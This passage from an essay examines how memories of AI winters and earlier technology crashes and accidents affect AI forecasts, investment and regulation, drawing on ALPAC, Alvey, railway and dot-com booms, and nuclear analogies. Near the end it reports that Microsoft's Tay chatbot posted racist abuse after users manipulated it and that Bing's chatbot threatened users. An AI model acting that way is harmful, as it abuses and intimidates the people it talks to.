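The wording of a question can also lead forecasters to give later dates. In the December 2024 survey, the forecast date for machines that can do every occupation was 56 years later than the date for HLMI. According to Portfolio, the survey's organizers think differences in the definitions and in how they asked the questions may partly explain the gap.

Memory is a poor explanation for this gap. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to questions, so the two groups should remember the winters about equally well, and the difference in their forecasts must come from the questions. That difference is five times the 11-year gap between the forecasts of respondents educated in Asia and those of everyone else.

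Grace and colleagues suggest several ways in which the questions could have produced it:

- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.
- Before they gave a date for all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made complete automation seem more distant.
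- People may imagine physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have answered when employers would use the machines, although the question asked when the machines would be feasible.

Small changes to the threshold also shift forecasts. In the 2018 conference survey, the median respondent expected AI to be able to automate 90% of human tasks in 25 years but 99% in 50. Requiring machines to do everything can therefore add decades to a forecast, even if the forecaster expects most of the change to come early. Adamczewski recommends combining the questions about tasks and occupations and reporting a range. For the 2023 survey, this method gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

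Many respondents had also hardly considered the questions before. Only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, and AI Impacts estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes. People who answer that quickly may be more easily swayed by the wording, but they may also rely more on whatever comes to mind, including a story about an AI winter.

Question wording affects forecasts most when the event is distant and loosely defined. It is much less likely to have caused the errors about test scores and company revenue, because forecasters knew fairly exactly what they were predicting. It is more likely that they extrapolated in a straight line, that they expected a slowdown, or that progress was unusually fast for 18 months.

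### An experiment that could separate the causes

The most convincing test would be to remind randomly chosen forecasters of the winters and compare their forecasts with a control group's. AI Impacts already varies the wording of its survey questions at random, so it could add a reminder to a future survey. Before giving their forecasts, one group would recall what they know about the collapse of expert systems, and the control group would recall something neutral, such as how researchers of that period shared their results. Asking people to recall the winter would be better than giving them an account of it, because an account might teach them something new and give them a good reason to change their forecasts.

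They would need a large sample. Let *d* be the size of the shift they want to detect, in standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/*d*²

people. In the cyberattack experiment, the clearest reminder shifted estimates by 0.15 standard deviations. To detect a shift of that size here, each group would need about 700 people. The December 2024 survey had 1,580 usable responses, enough for two groups if everyone answered the relevant questions. The 2023 survey had 2,778, just short of enough for four.

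The researchers should also ask for the probability of HLMI by a fixed year, not the year itself. Some people answer "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years, and a few such answers would make an average useless.

Each rival explanation predicts a different pattern of results, so the researchers could test them together by showing every group a series of past figures and asking for the next few values. Some people would see the figures labelled as AI scores, while others would see them without the label or on a logarithmic scale, where steady doubling looks like a straight line.

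| Cause of the slow forecasts | Effect of a reminder of the winters | Effect of removing the AI label | Effect of a logarithmic scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory of the winters | Slower forecasts | Faster forecasts | Little change |
| Reading growth as a straight line | No change | No change | Faster forecasts |
| Expecting any fast trend to slow down | No change | No change | Little change |

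The reminder is a cleaner test than removing the AI label, because people who don't know the figures are about AI also can't use their knowledge of new methods or rising investment. To identify forecasters who expect any trend to return to normal, the researchers could add a series that had recently slowed and see who predicted a recovery.

To show that memory makes forecasts worse rather than only shifting them, the survey would also need questions with answers due within a year, such as test scores or the length of tasks AI can complete. If the reminded group predicted slower progress and missed the results by more than the other group, memory would have reduced its accuracy. But if progress happened to slow that year, the same reminder would seem to improve the group's forecasts, so the researchers would have to repeat the experiment over several years.

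If the reminder had no effect, the winters might not influence forecasts, or researchers might already have them so firmly in mind that a reminder adds nothing. Asking another group to recall a time when AI progressed faster than they had expected could help tell these explanations apart. In the model by Bordalo and colleagues, memories compete for attention, so recalling a recent success should partly displace the winters and bring forecast dates forward. That result alone would not prove that the winters were responsible, since recalling a success could make anyone more optimistic. The change would also have to be largest among people who mentioned the winters when asked to explain their usual forecasts.

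## Remembered failures and investment in AI

A remembered failure could slow AI progress without changing anyone's forecast, by making governments or investors less willing to fund it. The effect of the memory is hard to separate from that of the failure itself, because a funder who stops paying for a technology that does not work is responding to evidence. Memory is a better explanation when funders stay away after the technology has improved, or when people who know the same facts but have lived through different events invest differently.

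### Machine translation after 1966

The US government largely stayed out of machine translation for more than 20 years after a short report by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). By 1964 the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had funded machine translation research for about a decade. They wanted a review, so their joint group set up ALPAC under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Two of its members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

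Hutchins explains in *ALPAC* (1996) that the ALPAC committee decided at the outset to consider only whether machine translation would soon save money or meet a practical need. It rejected the other possible reason for funding the research, which was that the subject posed an intellectual challenge relevant to the agencies' work. It also considered only the US government's need for translations from Russian, and it found plenty of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month.

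Machine translation was also slow. The Air Force's system took 109 days to deliver a document, mainly because people had to correct the output and prepare it for publication, while outside contractors took at least 65. Agencies could skip the corrections, but the committee assumed that readers would then need twice as long. Skipping corrections saved a fixed sum per document, but the extra time grew with each reader and cancelled out the saving at about 20 readers.

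One of the committee's comparisons was unfair. It printed samples from four current systems next to sentences from a 1954 demonstration and remarked that the older ones were more readable. But the 1954 program could handle only a small set of sentences that its builders had chosen, while the newer systems had to translate whatever scientific text they received. Hutchins calls this a major flaw, though he agrees that the quality was poor and did not seem to justify the money. He also thinks less was spent than people remember. Writers still repeat the committee's figure of $20 million, but this included computer equipment and unrelated linguistics. Hutchins estimates that American research in machine translation received $12 million to $13 million.

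Funding fell less suddenly than in the usual account. Government-funded projects had ended at two universities in 1962 and at Harvard in 1964. Georgetown University's project, which the committee singled out for criticism, had received no funding since 1963. Wayne State University's project continued until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975. Even so, Hutchins says the report ended substantial American funding for about 20 years.

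Researchers remembered the ALPAC report for at least as long. Hutchins writes that an interest in machine translation became "something to keep quiet about". In 1984 a panel at a computational linguistics conference discussed when the next ALPAC report was due, and in 1989 a Japanese survey of the field still named ALPAC in its title. But people remembered only part of what the committee had written. Pierce had also asked for reasonably large-scale funding of computational linguistics, the wider study of language by computer. In Earning My Turns' *These can be aptly compared with the challenges, problems, and insights* (2008), a researcher who went back to the report for a survey admits having forgotten, "if I ever knew", that it had a positive message.

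Poor translations are enough to explain the cuts of the 1960s, but they explain the later neglect less well. Research continued to progress in Europe and Japan, and Hutchins's shorter history of the field, *Machine Translation*, describes a revival in the 1980s based on new methods. The Texas project restarted in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens. If Siemens was right to fund it, American officials may have been relying on an outdated judgment of the technology.

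Low demand could also explain the American neglect of translation. In 1965, 76% of scientific articles were in English, so the American government had less use for translation than a European or Japanese exporter did. Even a committee with no memory of ALPAC might have decided that the government did not need it. The neglect therefore fits the idea that the memory of ALPAC kept money away, but does not prove it.

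### How Britain came back to AI

Britain's Lighthill report of 1973 gave a damning verdict on AI, but within about ten years the government was funding AI on a national scale. In July 1982 an industry minister told Parliament that "Fifth Generation" computing, a term coined in Japan, was likely to be very important to British industry and that Britain supported it only in a fragmentary way. He had already appointed a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom to advise him (Hansard, 1982).

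The resulting Alvey programme began in June 1983 and ran for five years. According to the House of Lords' 2018 report *AI in the UK*, it cost £350 million, of which the government paid £200 million and industry the rest. AI was only one part of it, alongside chips, software engineering and better ways for people to use computers.

Georghiou (2018), who spent seven years evaluating the Alvey programme, recalls in *To every thing there is a season* that the AI researchers who helped to plan it called their part "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" so that Lighthill's report would not taint their work. The memory of the report affected the name but did not prevent the funding. It may not explain all of the delay before 1983 either. Stansell, in *Alvey Provides Model For Collaboration*, blames Britain's slow start in the early 1980s on battles between government departments and hostility between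 university and industrial researchers.

Fear of a rival outweighed the memory of failure in this case, but it was no better a guide to the future. According to the historical note in the Lords' report, the Japanese project that had caused so much anxiety seems to have been the least successful of the big computing programmes of the 1980s. Alvey largely met its technical aims, although its AI work achieved less than other parts of the programme. But the British companies it was supposed to strengthen kept losing ground.

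In 1988 the government refused to fund a successor to Alvey. Ministers had a more recent disappointment to consider and had decided to put more effort into the European programme, ESPRIT, so Lighthill's report is a poor explanation for the decision. Alvey's directors had also assumed from early on that there would be a follow-up, and had built some projects that made sense only over ten years, while ministers thought they had paid for a single five-year programme.

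By 2018 Alvey was itself remembered as a failure. According to the Lords' historical note, its planners had not properly considered the lessons of the 1970s. Georghiou thought the new enthusiasm for AI sounded familiar, but he did not ask the government to spend less. He wanted it to train more people and involve the businesses that would use the results, which Alvey had neglected. Britain had just made AI one of four "Grand Challenges" in its industrial strategy. The memory of Alvey influenced advice about how the government should spend money on AI, but there is little sign that it reduced the amount.

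### Investors who had seen fewer crashes

Comparing fund managers of different ages isolates the effect of memory better than comparing one country at two dates, because the managers buy shares in the same market at the same time, while a country's other conditions change between dates. In *Inexperienced investors and bubbles*, Greenwood and Nagel (2009) studied American mutual funds during the technology boom that ended in the dot-com crash of 2000, using a manager's age as a stand-in for experience.

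Greenwood and Nagel found that around the peak of the dot-com bubble, younger managers' funds had more of their money in technology shares than older managers' funds, relative to a benchmark for each fund's investing style. The benchmark accounts for the fact that a fund specializing in fast-growing companies will own many technology shares whoever runs it. Younger managers, unlike older ones, also chased the trend in technology shares.

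One would expect this if older managers remembered earlier crashes. But younger managers may also have understood the internet better, or had more to gain from a year or two of very high returns early in their careers. Or they may have given too much weight to their own recent gains, which could explain the difference even if older managers didn't remember any losses.

The older managers were right to be cautious, because technology shares collapsed. If memory made them cautious, it improved their judgement. But they would have looked foolish if prices had kept rising for another five years, so one boom is not enough to show that experienced investors generally judge better.

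People sometimes invest in a bubble even when they recognize it. Hedge funds, which invest for wealthy clients and institutions, were heavily invested in technology shares during the dot-com boom. In *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004) conclude that the funds probably did not do this out of ignorance. They profited from the rise and avoided much of the fall by selling shares before they dropped. Someone who remembers past bubbles may therefore buy into a new one and plan to leave early. That plan can fail. The Irish Times' *Bubble trouble for informed investors* describes a working paper in which many experienced investors rode bubbles and suffered painful losses.

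None of these studies covers venture capitalists, who matter more to AI start-ups because they fund young companies. They usually hold their stakes for years and can't sell the moment a trend turns, so remembering the crash of 2000 might make them more careful than hedge funds. But those still in business may be the ones who made the most money from the internet and remember it fondly. Comparing venture capitalists who invested before 2000 with those who started later, matched by the type of company they fund, would help settle this.

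Someone who was 25 when the dot-com boom ended is now about 51, so many of today's investors were children at the time or not yet born. The investment site Trustnet reported that fund managers and private investors, especially younger ones, were taking a lot of risk in early 2026. Greenwood and Nagel found the same pattern, but it may have nothing to do with memory, since younger people have longer to recover from losses.

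### The present boom and its comparisons

Investors who don't remember a crash still hear about many past ones. WBUR reports in *Is the AI boom reminiscent of the 1870s railroad boom* (2026) that Liaquat Ahamed, a historian who has written a book about the crisis of 1873, is nervous about the parallels he sees between AI and the American railway boom that preceded the crisis. That boom ended when Jay Cooke's bank failed, bringing down more than a hundred railways and starting a five-year depression. Tiarsmith (2026) reports in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* that a Brookings paper projects spending on AI will take up an even larger share of the economy than the railways did.

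Hackaday's *Railway Mania As A Cautionary Tale* (2026) describes Britain's railway boom of the 1840s. Building a railway required an Act of Parliament, and members could invest in the companies whose bills they promoted. Nobody planned the network as a whole, so some cities got several lines to London and small towns got branches that could never make a profit. Profits were disappointing, some promoters turned out to be frauds, and the Bank of England's gold reserves ran short in 1847. After the crash, the larger companies bought the smaller ones cheaply. A company that expects a crash may therefore still have a reason to keep building if it expects to survive.

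The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that AI investment in the United States could reach about $9 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.2% of GDP a year, according to The Indian Express' *AI’s trillion-dollar bet*. He calculates that the American AI industry would need revenue of about $3.55 trillion a year by 2032 to earn a 10% return on that investment. It now earns a fraction of this, though OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion a year by July. Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion in the coming years, more than 100 times its 2025 revenue.

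Much of the money is borrowed. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as last year (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The hyperscalers' total debts and other commitments, such as long leases, exceed $4 trillion. Using a wider definition, the Bank had already counted about $450 billion of AI debt this year by the start of October (Dina, *‘Not everybody always wins’*, 2026).

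Borrowing makes a disappointment more dangerous. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $100 million and borrows $80 million of it. If the building and its chips then lose 15% of their value, the owners' stake shrinks from $20 million to $5 million, a loss of 75%. Lenders start to lose money if the value falls by more than 20%.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, bases its argument mainly on how companies are financing the AI boom. It calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and expects this to make trouble in one market spread more easily to others. In a typical circular deal, as newmoney's *AI* explains, a technology company invests in an AI developer, which spends the money on computing power from the same company. This raises the investor's revenue but makes it hard to tell how much independent demand exists.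 According to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, the Bank still considered share prices "stretched" on some measures, although major indices had fallen by 4% to 6% in three months.

These figures are worrying even to someone who doesn't remember the crashes of 1847 and 2000, so lenders who become more careful may simply be responding to the accounts. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that some private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system, have become choosier about AI projects because of concerns over credit quality. Any caution produced by the memory of past crashes has not stopped hyperscalers from doubling their borrowing, though they might have borrowed even more without that memory.

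### What the record of past booms predicts

Any single comparison, such as with the railways or the dot-com crash, runs into the reference class problem. William Gildea tried to avoid this by studying nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. About 200 of them had a boom that needed a physical buildout, as AI does. Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report that three in four of these booms ended in a bust, and that in the busts share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

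Two hundred cases are a much better basis for an outside view than the one or two earlier AI booms. But the result depends on what Gildea counted as a boom and a bust, and some cases, such as British bicycle makers in the 1890s, are very different from AI. Warren and Gildea see two features that AI shares with past busts. Investors can buy shares in companies that work only on the new technology, and outsiders are providing the money, much of it as debt. But builders in the past built more than customers would pay for, and so far AI companies have not. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure brings in $143 for every $100 a year that today's data centres cost, though circular deals may inflate that figure.

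The margin may not last. To cover the cost of the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, raising the $143 to about $385. If it grew by 40% a year, which would be very fast for almost any other industry, it would reach only $280 and leave more than a quarter of the cost uncovered. AI companies could therefore go bankrupt even while their products were improving and their sales were rising quickly. Companies can also cancel chips they have ordered but not received, which would reduce the shortfall but also the size of the investment boom.

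### A crash is not a stall

The term "AI winter" can mean either a fall in investment or a stall in what AI can do. Both happened at once with expert systems, which may be why people expect them to coincide again. But other technologies kept advancing after their investors lost large sums.

| Episode | What happened to the money | What happened to the technology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| British railways, 1847 | Share prices collapsed and many companies failed | Trains still run on some of the main lines |
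| American railways, 1873 | More than 100 railways went bankrupt | Railways remained a leading industry for decades |
| Internet companies, 2000 | Technology shares collapsed | Internet use kept growing |
| Machine translation, from the 1960s | Most American government funding ended | Work continued in Europe and Japan and revived in the 1980s |
| Expert systems, late 1980s | The market for the software and its special computers collapsed | Some programs stayed in use, but most companies gave up on the approach |

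Even investors can do well in the long run. Railways fell from 63% of the American stock market in 1900 to about 1% today, yet their shares outperformed the market as a whole over that period, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report reminds that hot tech doesn't equate with bubbles*. The comparison starts after the great railway crashes of the nineteenth century, so it doesn't show how someone who bought in 1872 would have done.

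Lists like the one above can also make survival look more certain than it is. A Foreign Affairs essay that predicts an AI crash followed by a sturdier industry cites a 2018 study that found a stock-market bubble accompanied each of the most revolutionary innovations of the past two centuries. The essay's argument appears in Russian in Minval Politika's *Глобальный крах бума искусственного интеллекта*. But a study of revolutionary innovations leaves out every technology that did not recover. American nuclear power, one of the busts in Gildea's collection, is a less comforting example because utilities ordered almost no new reactors for decades after the 1970s.

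AI may also depend more on continued spending than the railways did. A line built in 1846 could carry trains for a century even if the company that built it went bankrupt, and Hackaday argues that data centres differ from railways in this respect. AI chips go out of date within years, and developers need more of them to train larger models. A crash could therefore slow research directly.

A fall in investment would have to be very deep to stop AI progress. Suppose a company owns 200 units of computing power and buys another 100 each year. If it halves its purchases, it will still grow to 250 units after a year, instead of 300. Its total would fall only if it also retired more than 50 units of old chips that year. It might also be able to buy chips cheaply from bankrupt rivals, and researchers can find ways to get more out of the chips they have.

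A forecaster who expects a crash in AI investment should push back their forecast only by the delay it would cause. If investors pulled back for three years and AI progressed at half its usual speed during that time, human-level AI would arrive a year and a half later. Someone who moves a forecast from 2035 to 2060 because AI shares look like a bubble needs another reason to think that progress would stop.

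AI can also advance while its investors lose money. If a new method let models run on a tenth of the chips, the owners of half-empty data centres could lose a lot of money. A real stall in AI progress would probably cause a crash, because today's share prices assume large future profits. But a crash can have other causes, so a crash alone is only weak evidence of a stall. In November the Bank of England warned about AI's finances and noted in the same summary that the most advanced systems had kept improving since July.

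### A winter that someone can check

Predictions of a new AI winter are often too vague to be proved wrong. One forecaster avoided this in 2023 by defining a winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment, and gave it a 5% chance of happening by 2030. By this definition, a drop in enthusiasm or a stall in capability would not count as a winter unless investment also fell by that much.

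Even under this definition, the answer could depend on whether "investment" means only money for start-ups or also includes data centres, and on which year one uses as the starting point. If annual investment rose from $200 billion to $1 trillion and then fell to $450 billion, the 55% drop from the peak would count as a winter, even though companies would still be spending more than twice as much as at the start.

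A 5% forecast can be consistent with a record in which three in four booms went bust, because the two describe different events. Gildea's figure has no deadline, and a fall in share prices need not halve investment. Suppose AI has a 75% chance of a bust, half of that chance falls before the end of 2030, and investment halves in one bust out of three. The chance of a winter by 2030 is then 0.75 × 1/2 × 1/3, or about 12%. The last two numbers are guesses, and someone who thought that busts rarely halve investment could easily get back to 5%. The 5% forecast dates from before most of the present borrowing, which is a reason to make a new estimate.

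Readers will learn little about the forecaster's judgement from the outcome unless a winter arrives. If investment holds up until 2030, the forecaster who put the chance of a winter at 5% will have given that result a 95% chance, and one who put it at 20% will have given it 80%, so the evidence will favour the first by only about 1.2 to one. If investment halves, the evidence will favour the second by four to one.

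## Remembered accidents and earlier technologies in AI regulation

People who argue about AI rules mostly recall other technologies rather than the AI winters. A common argument is that Congress regulated social media too late and should act early on AI. Another is that governments regulated nuclear power so heavily after a few accidents that it stalled, and that they should hold back on AI. Politicians have drawn opposite lessons from each of these analogies.

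### Social media as the missed chance

In May 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, chaired a Senate hearing on AI. He said Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had to act on AI before the risks became real, according to Roll Call's *Senators use hearings to explore regulation on artificial intelligence* (2023). He listed the results of that failure, including online predators and toxic content that exploits children, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. That July he said the mistake had been "to delay and disregard the danger", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*.

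Republicans also compared AI to social media. In September 2023, Josh Hawley of Missouri complained that Congress had "outsourced social media to the biggest corporations in the world", according to PYMNTS's *US Senators Admit Tech Oversight Failures, Pledge Stronger Approach With AI*. In *Oversight of AI*, the law firm Gibson Dunn attributed the push to regulate to senators' regret over past failures and to the speed at which AI was developing and spreading.

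In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology scholar David Collingridge described the difficulty with the senators' argument about timing. While a technology is new, governments can change it easily but can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to change. Senators who regret waiting to regulate social media say more about the harm of acting late than about the risk of writing early rules for the wrong harms.

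Congress has passed little AI law, which suggests that this memory has not made it overreact. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) report in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that bills on deceptive election material, political advertising, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed despite support from both parties. They partly blame the nine private forums that the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held instead of public hearings. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Congress did pass a narrower law in 2025 that requires websites to remove intimate images posted without consent, including AI-generated ones.

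In March 2026 Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona still wanted Congress to avoid the kind of regret it feels about social media, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Kelly Outlines His Vision For AI Regulation* (2026). In November Senator John Hickenlooper, who was proposing a new committee on AI, acknowledged "a perception that we haven't done anything", as WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports. Lawmakers had been recalling their delay on social media for three years, but Congress still delayed on AI.

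Memories of earlier technologies may have influenced the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in July 2025 to drop a plan to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had negotiated a compromise, turned against the plan because Congress had not yet passed protections of its own, such as a children's online safety bill she had promoted for years. But she had other reasons to change her mind, since many governors and state attorneys general opposed the ban and Tennessee had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations.

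By September 2025, senators could cite reported cases involving AI chatbots and no longer needed social media as a warning about what AI might do to children. That month, three parents told senators that their children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using chatbots. Several senators responded by promoting bills that would make it easier to sue AI companies (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025). Hawley argued that the companies would not change until they had to face a jury.

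### The light-touch internet

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, remembers the same period as a success. At a May 2025 hearing transcribed by Tech Policy Press, he asked Congress to learn from the dawn of the internet, when Washington chose regulation that was "intentionally and decisively light touch". He gave the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as an example and contrasted it with Europe's "command and control policies". In the committee's *We Must Do Both*, he credits President Bill Clinton with an executive order that committed the government to the light-touch approach.

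The 1996 law that Cruz praises contains Section 230, which protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Senators at the chatbot hearing wanted to deny AI companies this protection. Both sides can be right, because the law may have helped American internet companies grow and also left some of the people they harmed without a remedy. Remembering the law more accurately would not settle how much harm is acceptable in exchange for growth.

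It is also unclear how much of the internet's success came from light regulation. American companies had a large home market, plenty of venture capital and close ties to leading universities, so they might have done nearly as well under somewhat stricter rules. WFTV quotes Cruz in November 2026 hoping that the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", so he has not treated the analogy as a reason to oppose every rule.

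### Nuclear power and the accident that ends an industry

The investor Marc Andreessen uses nuclear power as a warning against regulation. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) attacks the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that society should hold back a new technology until its makers show it is safe. He claims people invented the principle to stop civilian nuclear power, and suggests this was the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. He calls impeding AI "a form of murder", as 404 Media reported. His firm invests in AI companies, so he would gain from lighter rules.

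Others use the same history to argue for regulation. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Axios (2024) that government regulation was "essential" because a bad accident or misuse would set the industry back decades. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise argues that the government should prevent a disaster because public reaction to one could stall AI. It also warns against heavy rules based on speculative fears.

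Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, uses the Hindenburg, the airship that caught fire in 1937, as a warning for AI. He said that the fire turned airships into "a dead technology", according to Futurism's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event*, and he called a similar moment for AI "very plausible" in The Guardian's *Warning AI race to market raises risk of Hindenburg-style disaster* (2026). But aeroplanes were then about to take over the Atlantic routes, so airships might soon have disappeared even without the fire.

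The nuclear example has a similar problem. CNAS cites a statistical analysis that associates the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide, but American utilities had already placed their last order for decades in 1978. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered since 1974. Demand for electricity had slowed after the oil crisis of 1973, while construction costs and interest rates were rising. The accident did hurt the industry's reputation, and public support fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*.

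France kept building reactors after Three Mile Island and came to get about 70% of its electricity from them. An accident can badly damage an industry already in trouble, but a determined government can carry on with the technology. People who blame either regulation or lost trust for nuclear power's stall tend to leave out the economics.

Air travel kept growing for decades after a famous accident and the regulation that followed. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, and two years later Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency. Anyone who remembers only Three Mile Island and the Hindenburg will overestimate how often a famous accident, or the rules that follow it, stops a technology.

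### Borrowing from nuclear safety

Policymakers can learn from the nuclear industry's safety methods without deciding why the industry stalled. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts from each company to inspect the others' plants. The political scientist David Victor proposes something similar for AI in the L.A. Times article *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026). He distinguishes a regulator's job of learning about new risks and spreading that knowledge, which the institute does, from its job of imposing binding rules and penalties. Victor sits on the institute's advisory board, so he knows it well but is not neutral.

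Victor expects AI companies to be less willing to share staff and secrets than electricity companies were. The difference may be larger than he suggests, because AI companies compete for the same users. In 1979 most American electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they could explain their safety methods to each other without losing customers. Victor also thinks self-regulation works when companies fear that the government will otherwise impose something worse, and he doubts that Washington can still make that threat credible.

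In October 2026, OpenAI's former safety lead called for the "layers of redundancy" and slow planning found in nuclear plants (Chen 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). The comparison can also supply a standard of acceptable risk. In a study described by GlobeNewswire (2026), 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over five years and judged that, without further safeguards, 18 had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Neil Thompson of MIT, a co-author, said that nuclear power and aviation would treat such risks as intolerable. His comparison does not depend on any story about public panic. But the AI figures are expert judgements about events with little or no record, whereas engineers can estimate reactor risks partly from records of how often parts fail.

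Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to think about AI. She defends the practice against critics who point out that AI is software, that private companies lead its development and that it changes quickly. In her view, finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. For example, the Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and rivals might see a similar plan for AI the same way.

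This defence works for researchers who look to the past for ideas. It is weaker for a politician who uses the past to predict that AI will follow the same course as nuclear power, because that prediction requires the two to be alike. Even the familiar history may be unreliable. An essay from RWTH Aachen calls it too simple to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

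### Tay, Uber and Cruise

Three of AI's own accidents, in 2016, 2018 and 2023, led to clear changes at the companies involved, but their influence on anyone else is harder to establish.

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Users found they could get it to repeat and imitate offensive messages, and it soon posted racist abuse. Microsoft shut it down within a day. Peter Lee, who ran the research division, apologized on the company's blog and admitted that his team had overlooked this kind of attack. Microsoft's next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion.

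Microsoft therefore learned something specific from Tay, but its caution had limits. In February 2023 it launched a Bing chatbot that declared its love for a New York Times reporter and threatened other users. Microsoft then limited each conversation to five exchanges. Other companies' caution did not necessarily come from Tay. When Google held back its own chatbot in 2022, its leaders reportedly told staff that a large company risked its reputation if its answers were wrong, which they had reason to worry about whether or not they remembered Tay.

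A far more serious accident happened in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software repeatedly changed how it classified her and never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking while Uber's software was in control.

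After the fatal accident, Uber stopped testing for nine months, and Arizona's governor barred the company from the state's roads. When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh, it put two employees in each car and used the Volvo's braking system as a backup. The investigators recorded these changes, so their link to the accident is well documented. Toyota also paused its road tests, saying the death might upset its test drivers. In American Automobile Association surveys, the share of drivers who would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in the spring of 2018.

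It is much less clear that the death slowed the whole industry. Waymo opened a paid service in the same state, near Phoenix, nine months later. The industry missed its deadlines for 2020, but the technical problems were hard enough to explain that. Showing that the accident caused the delay would require finding companies that were ready to launch but waited because of it.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then misjudged the collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, calling the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting information about them. The dispute was partly over whether Cruise had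 shown officials the video of the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned.

California did not suspend Waymo, and in March 2024 it allowed the company to expand to Los Angeles. Officials treated two companies with similar technology differently, and Cruise's lack of candour gave them a good reason to do so. We would expect them to have become stricter with everyone if they had simply reacted to a frightening image of a driverless car. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it, and cited the cost and growing competition. The accident probably contributed, because it had set Cruise far behind its rivals, but the company's stated reasons do not prove this.

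### How one case can become a demand for rules

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) argues that a single case can lead to too much regulation. A vivid case makes a risk seem larger because people judge risks by how easily they can recall examples, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. People talk about the case and journalists cover it, which makes it even easier to recall, so more people worry and demand action. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade.

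A cascade of public alarm can keep going even if many people privately doubt it, because some take others' alarm as evidence and others keep quiet to avoid looking callous. Activists, companies and politicians can also start a cascade deliberately by publicizing a well-chosen case. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to buried chemical waste. They argue that the alarm there in the late 1970s went well beyond the evidence of harm, and it helped produce an expensive national clean-up law.

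Sensible people can end up wrongly alarmed when they learn from each other's opinions. Suppose a technology is safe, but everyone starts out undecided. Each person has private evidence that points the right way 60% of the time. They announce their opinions one after another, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own. If the first two people both say "dangerous", the third should agree even if their own evidence points to "safe", because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone afterwards is in the same position, so the group learns nothing more.

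The first two people are both wrong 16% of the time and both right 36% of the time. If they disagree, their opinions cancel out and the next two start afresh. The group therefore ends up wrongly alarmed with a probability of

0.16/(0.16 + 0.36) ≈ 31%.

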